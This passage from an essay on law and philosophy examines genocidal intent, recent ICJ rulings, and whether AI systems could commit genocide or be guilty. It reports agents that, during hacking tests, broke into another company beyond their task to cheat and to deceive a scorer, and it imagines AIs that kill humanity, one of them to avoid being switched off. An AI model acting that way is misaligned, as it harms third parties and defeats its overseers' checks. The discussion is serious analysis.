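Since Akayesu's trial a number of scholars have argued that knowledge should be enough for genocide, at least for some defendants.

Alexander Greenawalt, in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent* (1999), proposed convicting people of genocide if they take part in a campaign that targets members of a protected group and know that its "goal or manifest effect" is to destroy the group, wholly or partly. The best argument for this is the case of a soldier who shoots two hundred villagers under orders. He knows why his superiors want them dead but has no view on the matter himself. If a court convicts him only as an accomplice, it gives him the same label as someone who lent the killers a lorry. Requiring proof of purpose also favours defendants who were indifferent, and it makes prosecution harder, because prosecutors can usually prove what a defendant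 knew more easily than what he wanted.

Three scholars have tried to keep purpose in the definition of genocide without requiring it of every defendant. Claus Kress, in *The Darfur Report and Genocidal Intent* (2005), looks for the aim of destruction in the campaign as a whole, and requires the individual to know of that aim and at least accept that the group may be destroyed. Hans Vest, in *A Structure-Based Concept of Genocidal Intent* (2007), also ties the individual's intent to knowledge of the collective plan. Kai Ambos, in *What does "intent to destroy" in genocide mean?* (2009), distinguishes defendants by rank, so that knowledge is enough for foot soldiers but those who plan and direct the campaign must want the group destroyed.

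Defenders of the purpose standard can point to the text. "With intent to destroy" would be an odd way of saying "knowing that it will destroy", and "as such" suggests that the group's identity must be part of the killer's reasons. They can also argue that genocide needs to remain a distinct crime. If a ministry lets a factory poison a river because filters are expensive, knowing that a small people downstream will die out, the officials may be guilty of something as bad as genocide. But they are not doing what the organisers did in Rwanda, and we would describe both crimes less precisely if we used the same word for them. Historians have a similar argument about colonial governments whose policies killed whole peoples without anyone having decided to kill them.

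The purpose standard seems better for leaders. The dispute is closer for obedient killers, because convicting them as accomplices recognises that they knew of the plan but understates what they did with their own hands. If a government used AI to find and kill a minority, the technicians who kept the system running and knew what it was for would be in the obedient soldier's position. The tribunals would treat them as accomplices, while Ambos would allow a court to convict them as perpetrators.

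The dispute matters less for a superintelligence acting alone. Kress, Vest and Ambos all rely on a plan made by other people to supply the purpose that the perpetrator lacks. This AI has no superiors, so if it doesn't aim to destroy a group, nobody does. Greenawalt's phrase "manifest effect" could cover it, but only if it was conducting a campaign that targeted members of a protected group. That would exclude the polluting AI, whose factories overheat the planet without targeting anyone.

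### How courts infer intent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states and does not try individuals, has had to decide three times whether a state committed genocide. It requires evidence that is "fully conclusive". If there is no written plan, the accusing state may rely on a pattern of conduct. But in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court held that the pattern had to be one that could only point to an intent to destroy the group. In 2015, in Croatia's case, it explained that this intent must be the only inference anyone could reasonably draw.

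Both claimants largely lost. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that in 2007 the Court found genocide at Srebrenica but could not attribute it to Serbia. It held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to cooperate in punishing it. In 2015 the Court found that both Croats and Serbs had committed serious crimes, but that special intent had not been proven on either side. An army that murders some civilians and frightens the rest into leaving may only want the territory, and the claim of genocide failed as long as that explanation was reasonable.

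On 19 November 2026 the Court held for the first time that a state had committed genocide. The Gambia had sued Myanmar over the army's "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, which followed an attack by Rohingya insurgents in August 2017. According to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules*, the Court accepted that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 people. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The judges found, by nine votes to six, that the army had killed Rohingya, seriously harmed them and imposed measures to prevent births, all with intent to destroy a substantial part of the group.

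Myanmar offered three other explanations: it was fighting insurgents, it was driving people out, or it was punishing them collectively. The majority thought none of these accounted for the evidence as a whole. Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* quotes President Iwasawa as saying that the violence "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population". The section headings in the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026) indicate what persuaded the majority. They include hate speech, attacks on children, sexual violence, and the burning of Rohingya villages followed by the organised settlement of other communities on the land.

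The Court also clarified that under the "only reasonable inference" test, a court must be sure that the intent to destroy existed, but it need not have been the only intent. A government may want both to defeat insurgents and to destroy the people they come from, just as Jelisić could have wanted both to enjoy himself and to destroy the Muslims of Brčko.

The six dissenters, including Kress, a judge ad hoc (appointed for a single case), did not think the other explanations had been ruled out. His position fits his scholarship, in which he relaxes the standard for individuals only once the aim of the whole campaign is clear. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes that the dissenters complained of blurring, because the majority repeated the old tests but applied them to evidence that would equally fit ethnic cleansing. Cohen and Shany's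 *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) makes much the same criticism and doubts that the blurring will strengthen the Convention. Milanovic concludes, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), that the Court kept its definition of intent and its high standard of proof but became substantially more flexible in assessing the evidence. He considers this legitimate on the whole. The change will matter in the genocide cases still before the Court, including the one about Gaza.

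Even the more flexible approach would not help a prosecutor much against an AI that killed everybody, because courts have inferred special intent largely from selection. The judges in Akayesu asked whether the killers had spared people outside the group, and the ICJ's majority relied on the army's selective targeting of Rohingya villages. An AI that killed everyone would have killed on the largest possible scale, but without selecting any group. A prosecutor could show that it had killed every Rohingya, but the defence would only have to point out that it had killed everyone else too.

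### Can humanity be the victim?

One could reply that this defence is absurd, because whoever kills everyone destroys every group that the Convention protects, including the Rohingya, the Swedes and the Sikhs. A person who wipes out ten peoples commits ten genocides. It would be very strange if he were acquitted of all ten because he went on to kill everyone else.

That seems right about a killer who targets one people after another. If he destroyed each people because of what it was, he committed genocide every time, even if he eventually destroyed them all. The AIs in the three cases never chose their victims by group. The harvesting AI takes a Swede apart for the carbon, and would have done the same to a Sikh or a tree.

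The ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004) quotes a passage in which the appeal judges called genocide "a crime against all humankind", because those who commit it deprive humanity of the richness that its different peoples provide. This explains why everybody has a stake in protecting each group, but it doesn't make humanity one of the groups. The Convention's wording also assumes that there are people outside the group, most obviously where it mentions transferring children "to another group". The drafters were plainly thinking of divisions among people, so it would be hard to argue that the human race is a "racial group".

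The killings in Cambodia raised the question of how broadly to read the definition of genocide. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled the country, caused the deaths of perhaps 1.7 million people through execution, starvation and forced labour. Most of the dead, like most of their killers, were ethnic Khmer. In 2018 a UN-backed court in Phnom Penh convicted two surviving leaders, Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan, of genocide against the Vietnamese minority, and Nuon Chea also of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim people. Neither was charged with genocide against the Khmer. The court instead treated those deaths as crimes against humanity, including extermination.

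Some lawyers think the law could have gone further. Hurst Hannum argued in 1989 that the Khmer Rouge had set out to destroy a part of the Khmer national group, and that nothing in the Convention requires the killers to come from a different group. He was right about the second point. The first is harder to sustain, because the Convention requires an intent to destroy the group "as such". The regime killed Khmer people because it took them for class enemies, spies or supporters of the old government, and it wanted the Khmer nation to survive in a purified form. A UN group of experts considered the question in 1999 and took no position. The Cambodian case is in one way easier than omnicide, because the Khmer are at least a national group.

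Some countries have adopted wider definitions. Canada's *Crimes Against Humanity and War Crimes Act* (2000) covers only what already counts as genocide under international law, though its phrase "an identifiable group of persons" might seem to include all of humanity, since an AI could identify humans. Canada's Criminal Code, which makes it a crime to advocate genocide, defines an identifiable group as a "section of the public" distinguished by features such as colour, religion, sex or disability, so the term cannot cover everyone. France goes further and includes groups defined by any "arbitrary criterion". This would include a group such as left-handed people, but the killer must still distinguish members from non-members.

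If parliaments added humanity to the list of protected groups, the three AIs would no longer have the same defence. The pre-emptive AI would probably be guilty, because it kills people for being human. It regards all humans as the kind of creature that might switch it off, and so kills babies as well as engineers. The harvesting AI would have a better defence, since it has no more interest in humans than in any other source of carbon. The polluting AI would have the best defence, because it is not targeting anyone. A cult that wanted to exterminate humanity would fit the amended definition more closely than any of the three.

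The pre-emptive AI might also commit genocide under present law if it proceeded in stages. Suppose it decides that only one country can build a rival, and begins with a virus designed to kill that country's people wherever they live. It has then singled out a national group, and its military reasons would not be a defence, just as they were not for the planners at Srebrenica. If it instead kills everyone within five hundred miles of a chip factory, it has selected its victims by location rather than nationality, though the number of dead could be the same.

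### What is special about destroying a group

An AI could avoid a conviction for genocide by killing more people, which may seem perverse. Whether it is depends on what the crime is meant to condemn. The two best-known accounts of its purpose come from a lawyer and a philosopher.

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, coined the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He meant a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life, with the aim of annihilating the group. The perpetrators attack individuals for belonging to the group. Lemkin's idea was broader than the Convention's definition and included attacks on a people's language, religion and economy. He thought the whole world lost something when a people disappeared, because the world's culture is made up of what different peoples contribute.

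Omnicide would cause all these losses at once, so nothing in Lemkin's account makes it less serious than genocide. But it would come about differently. Lemkin described an occupier who destroys one people's way of life and then imposes his own, whereas the polluting AI is not hostile to anyone's way of life. Omnicide would also leave nobody for whom the world was poorer, which makes the loss harder to describe in Lemkin's terms, though surely no smaller.

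In *Genocide and Social Death* (2003), the American philosopher Claudia Card argued that genocide is distinguished from other mass murders by "social death", the loss of the relationships and traditions through which people understand who they are. A community that loses its language, its elders and its children's connection to the past suffers this loss even if many of its members survive. Those who are killed may also suffer it before they die. A woman whose persecutors take her from her family, forbid her religion and bury her in an unmarked pit has lost more than someone who is shot in the street.

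On her account, a virus that killed everyone overnight would cause eight billion deaths but very little social death beforehand. Slowly heating the planet could cause a great deal of social death, as people abandoned their cities, lost one another and stopped having children. So of the three AIs, the one furthest from genocide in law might do the most damage of the kind Card thought central to genocide. It seems fair to object that she describes how dreadful genocide is for its victims without showing why lawyers should define it that way, since somebody who causes social death by accident has not done what the Nazis did. But she does explain why we should not assume that a legal definition built around intent captures everything that makes genocide terrible.

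### Extermination

Extermination would be a better charge than genocide against someone accused of killing humanity, or of trying to. Under Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), extermination includes inflicting conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population", such as by cutting off food or medicine. The prosecutor need not prove special intent. Under the Statute's general rule, a person intends a result if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. By this definition, the cargo bomber would have intended his passengers' deaths.

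Charging the killing as a crime against humanity instead of genocide would not suggest that it was less serious. The ICTR found it difficult to rank the two crimes by gravity when it sentenced Akayesu. The Yugoslavia tribunal allowed convictions for both in Krstić's case because each crime requires something that the other does not.

For killing to count as extermination, it must be part of a widespread or systematic attack "directed against any civilian population". Harvest and Pre-emption easily meet this requirement. Pollution may not, because on the usual reading civilians must be the primary object of the attack. The factories are not directed against anyone, and it would be strange to call their waste heat an attack.

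The attack must also follow from the policy of a state or an organisation. If a government or a company sent the AI to do the killing, a prosecutor could probably prove such a policy. If the AI acted for itself, she would have to argue that the AI was an organisation. In 2010, a majority of the ICC judges considering the violence after Kenya's elections held that an organisation need not resemble a state, as long as it has the capacity to carry out such an attack. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented because he thought an organisation must have some of the characteristics of a state. A superintelligence would have the capacity, but all the judges were thinking of organisations made up of people.

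The last difficulty is finding a defendant. The ICC can try only natural persons, which excludes both the AI and the company that built it. The company's founder or chief engineer could stand trial if there were evidence that they knew of the attack and had the required intent. Any trial would have to follow a failed omnicide, but both the Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute cover attempts.

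The table applies present law to the three AIs, assuming that an AI can have intentions, that a court could try it, and that all three kill everyone without singling out any nation or religion.

| Requirement | Harvest | Pre-emption | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five acts | Yes, killing | Yes, killing | Yes, if knowingly causing death is enough |
| Victims belong to protected groups | Yes, almost all of them | Yes, almost all of them | Yes, almost all of them |
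| "In whole or in part" | Every group in whole | Every group in whole | Every group in whole |
| Aim of destroying a group | No, it wants carbon | Doubtful, since it wants every person gone but does not think of them as groups | No |
| Knowledge that the groups will be destroyed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "As such" | No | No | No |
| Genocide? | No | No | No |

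## Can the AI itself be guilty?

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could hack. During the testing, about 700 of its agents, each a running copy of a model working on a task by itself, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do it, and nobody died. If a human employee had done the same, prosecutors would have asked what he knew and what he intended. Investigators could ask much the same about the agents, because the agents write out their reasoning as they work.

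The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside what the test allowed. Some also asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Fortune's (2026) claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" was therefore wrong, or at least misleading. It went further than OpenAI's (2026) first statement, which described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

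The agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to cheat without failing the test. An AI labelled the apparent motives of a hundred agents that joined at the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score them, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and OpenAI's own accounts put more weight on the search for solutions. The agents attacked the company partly because they wrongly thought the scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, and they wanted to get around that check.

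In its later technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended". This is true of OpenAI's staff, but it leaves open whether the agents intended the break-in.

Someone who says that the agents were guilty could mean any of four things:

1. They behaved as if they had aims. A chess computer does this too when it goes after your queen.
2. They had intentions, so they really meant to break in.
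3. They could grasp moral reasons, so the fact that an act would wrong somebody could be a reason for them not to do it.
4. They deserved blame or punishment.

Evidence that an AI has aims isn't enough to show that it is guilty, though it is easy to treat it as if it were. A human burglar who plans a break-in almost always has the other features that guilt requires, so courts seldom need to consider them separately. We can't assume that an AI with aims has those other features too.

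### Testing a machine for intent

Ashton drew his definitions of intent from criminal law so that a court could apply them to an algorithm. An algorithm can intend things only if it can choose between actions, predict their effects using its own model of the world, make plans and prefer some outcomes to others. It then directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

1. It could have acted differently.
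2. It could observe or infer the result.
3. It foresaw that its action could cause the result.
4. It aimed at the result.

Aims can be hard to identify, so Ashton also counts the last condition as met if the algorithm had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. He gives the example of somebody who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, and who could hardly say that he wasn't aiming to do harm.

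This reasoning works for the gunman but counts too many other outcomes as intended. The man who set his bomb to go off after landing would have directly intended the passengers' deaths, because he could have left it at home. A careful driver who runs someone over would have intended that too, because he could have taken the bus. Ashton recognizes the problem and remarks that a self-driving car built to avoid every such risk might never leave the garage. It seems better to treat the existence of a safer option as evidence of an aim than as a replacement for it.

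Investigators can look inside an algorithm, unlike a human defendant. If a system explicitly forecast that its factories would kill everyone, they could find that forecast instead of relying on what the system said afterwards. But some systems learn which actions lead to reward without predicting what those actions will do, so it is hard to say what they foresaw.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that defines an aim more exactly. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If her car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still burn the garage, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

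More formally, an agent does something because of an outcome if

value of acting ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed.

Both values are the agent's own expectations. When several outcomes together satisfy the formula, only the smallest set that does so counts as intended. This excludes side effects that only accompany the real reason.

Suppose an AI would gain 100 points from the carbon in everyone's bodies. It kills everyone with a gas, and machines that are already running collect the bodies. The AI loses 10 points by using the gas, so it ends up with 90. If everyone were certain to die anyway, the machines would still collect the bodies, and the AI would get all 100 points by not using the gas. It therefore uses the gas only to bring about the deaths, which means that it intends them.

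Another AI builds factories that give it computing power worth 100 points, and it again loses 10 points by building. The waste heat kills everyone. If everyone were certain to die anyway, the AI would still build, because it would gain 90 points by building and 0 by not building. It therefore does not intend the deaths. It does intend to get the computing power, because if that were guaranteed, it would not build and would avoid losing the 10 points.

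| The AI's plan | Value of acting | Value of not acting, if everyone dies anyway | Deaths intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas people, then let machines collect the bodies | 90 | 100 | Yes |
| Take living people apart for carbon | 90 | 0 | No |
| Build factories that overheat the planet | 90 | 0 | No |
| Build factories that cost 110, and gain 20 from people being gone | 10 | 20 | Yes |

The second row looks wrong. This AI gets its carbon by taking living people apart. It would get none if they simply died, so under the test, as under Bennett's, it does not intend their deaths. The first two rows differ only in whether death comes before the carbon in the AI's plan or along with it, and it would be odd if that settled whether the AI meant to kill. Putting the question in mathematical form has not solved the problem of closeness.

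The last row is more sensible. This AI would end up 10 points worse off by building the factories if nobody died, so it needs the deaths to make the plan worthwhile. If building the factories subtracted only 10 points, it would build them anyway, and the 20 points for the deaths would be a bonus. An AI can welcome people's deaths without intending them, just as someone can be pleased to inherit money from an aunt without having murdered her.

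The test covers only direct intent, so it would clear the cargo bomber too. For the polluting AI, we would also need to check whether it saw the deaths as virtually certain.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by changing its situation and seeing whether it behaved differently. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it told him to take the aspirin. This suggests that it had been trying to get him to seek help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user said he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 wanted the user to learn how to make explosives, but more likely the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about or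 made it more cautious.

Anyone testing a dangerous AI would have the same trouble. If engineers told the AI that everyone was about to die anyway, it might change its plans either because it had learned something new or because it suspected a test.

The test may also be too weak to establish intention. A thermostat heats a room but would leave the heating off if the room were certain to be warm anyway, so on the behavioural version of the test, it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers "a very broad range of systems", and think it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Passing the test is good evidence that a system behaves as if it had aims, but we need some further reason to say that it has intentions.

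### Does the machine really mean it?

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the boldest case that current AI systems have intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of what chatbots do, such as ChatGPT correctly answering a question about the capital of Chad. If it answered the question, they argue, it knew the answer, and if it knew the answer, it believed it. If it then suggests a hotel there, it has done something, and doing something involves an intention. We accept each of these inferences without question when we talk about people.

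Even if a chatbot only predicts the next word, as critics usually object, Cappelen and Dever think it could still have beliefs, just as a person can even if she is only a collection of cells. Chatbots also invent facts and make mistakes in reasoning, but so do people, and we don't conclude that those people have no minds. Cappelen and Dever add that thought may not require a body or having seen the things one talks about. They leave aside whether the AI is conscious.

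The argument is weakest at the start. A speaking clock tells you the time without believing that it is half past three, and perhaps ChatGPT answers questions only in the same loose sense. But newer systems do much more, which counts against this. The agents in July worked for days, changed their plans when something failed, asked each other for advice and divided up the work. One of the coordinating agents seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it learned that the company's systems had no connection to its own test, as you would expect if it had seen the attack as a means to an end. We could describe all this without mentioning intentions, but it would be much harder to predict what the agents would do next.

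Models learn from human writing and can imitate many kinds of people, including hackers, so the agents may only have been playing a part, but that wouldn't show that they lacked intentions. An actor playing Macbeth who really stabs the man playing Duncan can't defend himself by saying that he was in character. A better objection is that the agents' written reasoning may not show what actually caused their behaviour. That is a good reason to treat the quotations with care, though people's explanations of their own behaviour aren't always accurate either. On balance, it seems reasonable to say that such agents have intentions in a sense at least close to the ordinary one.

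The American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think the law should avoid this question. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they treat an AI as something that acts on people's behalf and can do harm, but has no intentions of its own. They think the law should judge its behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and place the duties on the people and companies that design and deploy it. If a chatbot falsely says that a senator took bribes, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable precautions, without having to decide whether the chatbot knew the claim was false. Where a law does require intent, one option is to presume that the AI intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

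This presumption resembles the 1960 rule on foresight that Parliament later reversed. That rule was unfair to people who had failed to foresee what others would have foreseen. It might not be unfair to an AI, particularly if nobody proposed to punish it, so the rule could work better for machines than for people.

But an approach that ignores intentions misses a difference that matters to the people at risk. Suppose one AI running a power station kills a thousand people because it misreads a gauge, and another kills a thousand because it wants the workers out of the way. Engineers can correct the first AI's error, but if they fix whatever allowed the second AI to kill, it will look for another way. We would need to know whether an AI had killed by mistake or on purpose even if we had no interest in blaming it.

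As a middle course, some proposals made in 2026 would let courts treat goal-directed behaviour as a substitute for a guilty mind. A judge could consider whether the machine had kept pursuing the same result when its first plan failed, or had passed over a safer option, without deciding whether it really had a mind. Much of the evidence from July would be relevant. But it is hard to decide how much of this behaviour is enough, because a heat-seeking missile also changes course to follow its target. Even a perfect substitute for intent would not establish guilt, because a being can intend to kill without being able to understand why killing is wrong.

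### The child, the sow and the psychopath

In February 2000 a six-year-old boy in Michigan shot and killed a classmate, Kayla Rolland, with a gun he had found in the house where he was staying. He may well have meant to shoot her. The prosecutor did not charge him, because a child of six can't understand what he is doing well enough to be guilty of murder. A young man who lived in the house went to prison for involuntary manslaughter.

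A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be blamed for failing to. Besides having intentions, it must understand what it is doing, have some control over it, and be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, at least some of the time. The boy had some understanding and control, but he could not recognise moral reasons or act on them. Most philosophers accept something like these conditions, although they disagree about how much each requires.

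Ashton notes that some accounts of moral responsibility require the agent to know the moral significance of its act. He finds this requirement problematic for an AI and relies instead on the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. But that rule is fair to adults because they can find out what the law requires and see why it applies to them. The rule would not answer someone who said that the boy in Michigan had not understood.

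Animals are even further from meeting the conditions for guilt. In 1457 a court in Burgundy tried a sow and her six piglets for killing a five-year-old boy. It sentenced the sow to hang but spared the piglets for lack of evidence. No one doubts that the sow attacked the child or that she was pursuing some goal when she did. The trial seems absurd now because she could not have held back out of respect for his life.

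Unlike the sow, chatbots can explain why murder is wrong, often better than many people can, and the agents in July raised ethical objections unprompted. So the closest human comparison may be the psychopath, who knows what other people call wrong but feels little or no concern for those he hurts.

Psychologists disagree about how well psychopaths understand morality. Most people, even children, think that hitting someone would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, while talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In 1995 James Blair found that a small group of psychopaths in British secure hospitals did not draw this distinction. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked American prisoners to sort a list of acts into these two kinds, after telling them how many most people would consider wrong even without a rule. Prisoners who scored high for psychopathy did about as well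 as the others, so they may know which acts are morally wrong but not care.

Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are morally responsible for the harm they do. Neil Levy argues that they are not, because they can't grasp what makes it wrong as opposed to merely forbidden. Matthew Talbert thinks they can still be blameworthy, because a psychopath who understands that his victim will suffer, and treats this as no reason to stop, shows contempt for the victim whether or not he could have seen things differently. In practice, the law mostly matches Talbert's view, since courts regularly send psychopaths to prison.

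If Talbert is right, the harvesting AI looks guilty. It knows that people want to live, and this counts for nothing when it decides what to do. But the AI differs from the psychopath in a way that may matter. A psychopath usually objects when somebody cheats or hurts *him*. He knows from his own case what it is to have interests that others can disregard, and he makes demands of other people that he won't let them make of him. An AI that only wanted prime numbers might not resent anything that people did to it. It could know why people object to murder without seeing any reason not to murder, just as an anthropologist can know why a tribe won't eat a certain bird without seeing any reason not to eat it.

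The agents in July are harder to classify because a few of them did respond to moral objections. Besides the one that refused, Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that asked the others whether it could email a researcher to get access to his data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first accepted the veto, although both were involved in a much more serious wrong at the time. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that if a person's way of making decisions can respond to one good reason to act differently, it can respond to others. On that view, a single refusal might show that the agents had the capacity that moral responsibility requires.

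This conclusion seems premature. Models choose their words partly at random, so one agent among hundreds might refuse by chance. A better test would change only the moral stakes, for example by having the same attack also cut off a hospital's power, and check whether many more agents refused. The investigation did not cover how far the agents would have gone in more harmful circumstances. If more of them refused as the harm increased, that would be evidence that moral reasons influenced them somewhat. It would not show that they understood those reasons as we do, but we rarely ask for more evidence than this from other people.

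Even if an AI only does what its training has made it do, that alone does not excuse it, since people's characters have causes too. But training that rewards wrongdoing may reduce its blame. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model behind most of the attack for cheating and for going outside its limits. If parents gave their son sweets every time he stole, we would blame the parents more and the boy somewhat less, at least until he was old enough to question what they had taught him. To judge an AI's guilt, we would also need to know whether it could ever question its training in this way.

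### Resentment

P. F. Strawson approached blame by looking at how people feel when somebody hurts them. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Resentment is a response to the attitude another person shows towards us, and expresses a demand that he treat us with some regard.

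We sometimes drop this demand because of what happened, for instance if the person slipped, and sometimes because of who he is. With a small child or someone suffering from a delusion, we tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude. We ask how to manage or treat him and how to protect ourselves, and we stop expecting him to answer to us as an equal. With children this is a matter of degree, because parents gradually begin to hold a child responsible as part of raising him.

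It would be easy to resent an AI that killed your family, but whether the resentment made sense would depend on whether the AI was capable of giving people the regard that resentment demands. If it could have learned to see that people's lives matter but did not, resenting it would be more appropriate than resenting a flood. If it could only ever have treated what people said as information about how they behave, there would be nobody to address the demand for regard to, and Strawson's objective attitude would be the right one.

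On Strawson's account, this could change. If people one day lived among AI systems that kept promises, objected to unfair treatment and apologised for their mistakes, they might come to hold those systems responsible without ever deciding to. But they could be mistaken, because a company could train a chatbot to apologise well only because customers who get an apology cancel fewer subscriptions.

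### Would it have to be conscious?

In *Moral Zombies* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel anything. In her view, someone who has never felt pain or pleasure can't understand what is wrong with causing pain, however well they use the word. Such a system might follow moral rules, but not for moral reasons.

It is not obvious that guilt requires the capacity to feel. A man born unable to feel physical pain can understand that he must not break other people's arms. He has presumably suffered in other ways, so he is not a perfect counterexample, but he shows that someone can grasp a moral reason without having felt the harm it concerns. Many people also hold companies responsible for what they do, though few think companies are conscious.

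Suppose two AIs behave identically and kill the same people, but only one is conscious. Both follow the same plans, so it is hard to see why only the conscious one would count as intending to kill. It is much more natural to think that only the conscious one could deserve to suffer for it, because the other can't suffer. So consciousness probably matters more to punishment than to intention. Its importance for blame depends on whether Véliz is right about understanding.

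### Punishing a model

After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model that had been mainly responsible, encrypted it and blocked researchers from using it. OpenAI did this to prevent further harm rather than to punish the model, although the measures resemble solitary confinement. In the same way, it makes sense for a zoo to move a dangerous tiger to a stronger cage whether or not the tiger is guilty.

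Punishment is usually also meant to deter, and an AI that cares about its goals could in principle be deterred by a threat to them. The agents in July already believed that the scorer would fail them if it caught them cheating, and they responded by trying to deceive it. Threatening to shut them down might have worked no better, since some agents damaged or ended their own runs so that the others could learn something. An AI that worried more about getting caught might only get better at hiding what it was doing.

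Engineers could retrain the offending model until it never broke into anything again, but that might not count as reform. We might say they had reformed it if they changed it only slightly, but if they changed nearly everything, they would have replaced it with a new model that had done nothing wrong. It is also unclear whom to punish. About nineteen in twenty of the agents involved in the July attack were copies of the research model, so the one that refused was probably a copy too. Punishing the model would therefore also punish the agent that refused. We could try to punish only the copies that joined in, but those processes had already stopped.

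Retribution is the hardest purpose of punishment to make sense of here. If the AI can't suffer or lose anything it values, no punishment can hurt it. If it can, we would have to decide how much suffering to impose on a being whose character was designed by others. Making a thousand copies of it suffer to match the number of victims would not help.

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), nevertheless argue that punishing an AI would not be incoherent. A conviction could publicly condemn what happened and recognise that the victims were wronged. But they think it would generally be better to change the rules for the people and companies behind the AI. That seems right, partly because a company would prefer the public to blame its product rather than the company itself.

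### A killing without a murderer

If an AI can intend to kill but is not a moral agent, it could kill everyone intentionally without murdering anyone. The harvesting AI would be roughly like the six-year-old with the gun, except that it would understand death far better than he did. This sounds paradoxical only because nearly all intentional killers so far have been people we could also blame.

The same would go for genocide. Suppose that an AI set out to destroy a people because of who they were. It would have the aim that special intent requires, but the Convention provides for punishing "persons", and the AI could not be guilty in the way that the organisers of the Rwandan genocide were. It would still be natural to call what happened to its victims genocide, even though we could not point to anyone who committed it.

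Even if the AI were innocent, people could switch it off or destroy it in self-defence, just as you may be allowed to kill a man who is falling towards you through no fault of his own and would otherwise kill you. It would be hard to say that the AI had acted *wrongly* if a being that can't respond to moral reasons has no duties. The people who built or released it might still have failed in their own duties.

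The AI's intentions would not automatically make the people involved guilty. As Ashton points out, English law treats a person who knowingly helps with a crime as an accessory only if somebody else commits the crime. If the AI can't commit a crime, a person who helped it can't be an accessory. A man who used the AI as a weapon would still be a murderer in his own right. A technician who saw what it was planning and kept it running to keep his job would be harder to convict, and a prosecutor would have to show what he himself knew and intended, however clear the AI's plans were.

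## Armed forces that let AI choose whom to kill

Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that their army had let a computer program choose many of the people it bombed in Gaza. His report, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), came out six months into the war, which began on 7 October 2023 when Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. If the officers were right, people decided how many mistakes were acceptable and how many bystanders could die, and left most of the choice of victims to software. The army denies much of the officers' account.

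### What the officers alleged and what the army replied

According to the officers, the army gave the program, called Lavender, data about known members of Hamas and of a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender learned which features these people shared, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, the officers said, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. A 2021 book by an Israeli intelligence commander describes a similar machine, in which being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months can raise a person's rating.

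About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the evidence behind each name. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. The people Lavender marked by mistake included policemen, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

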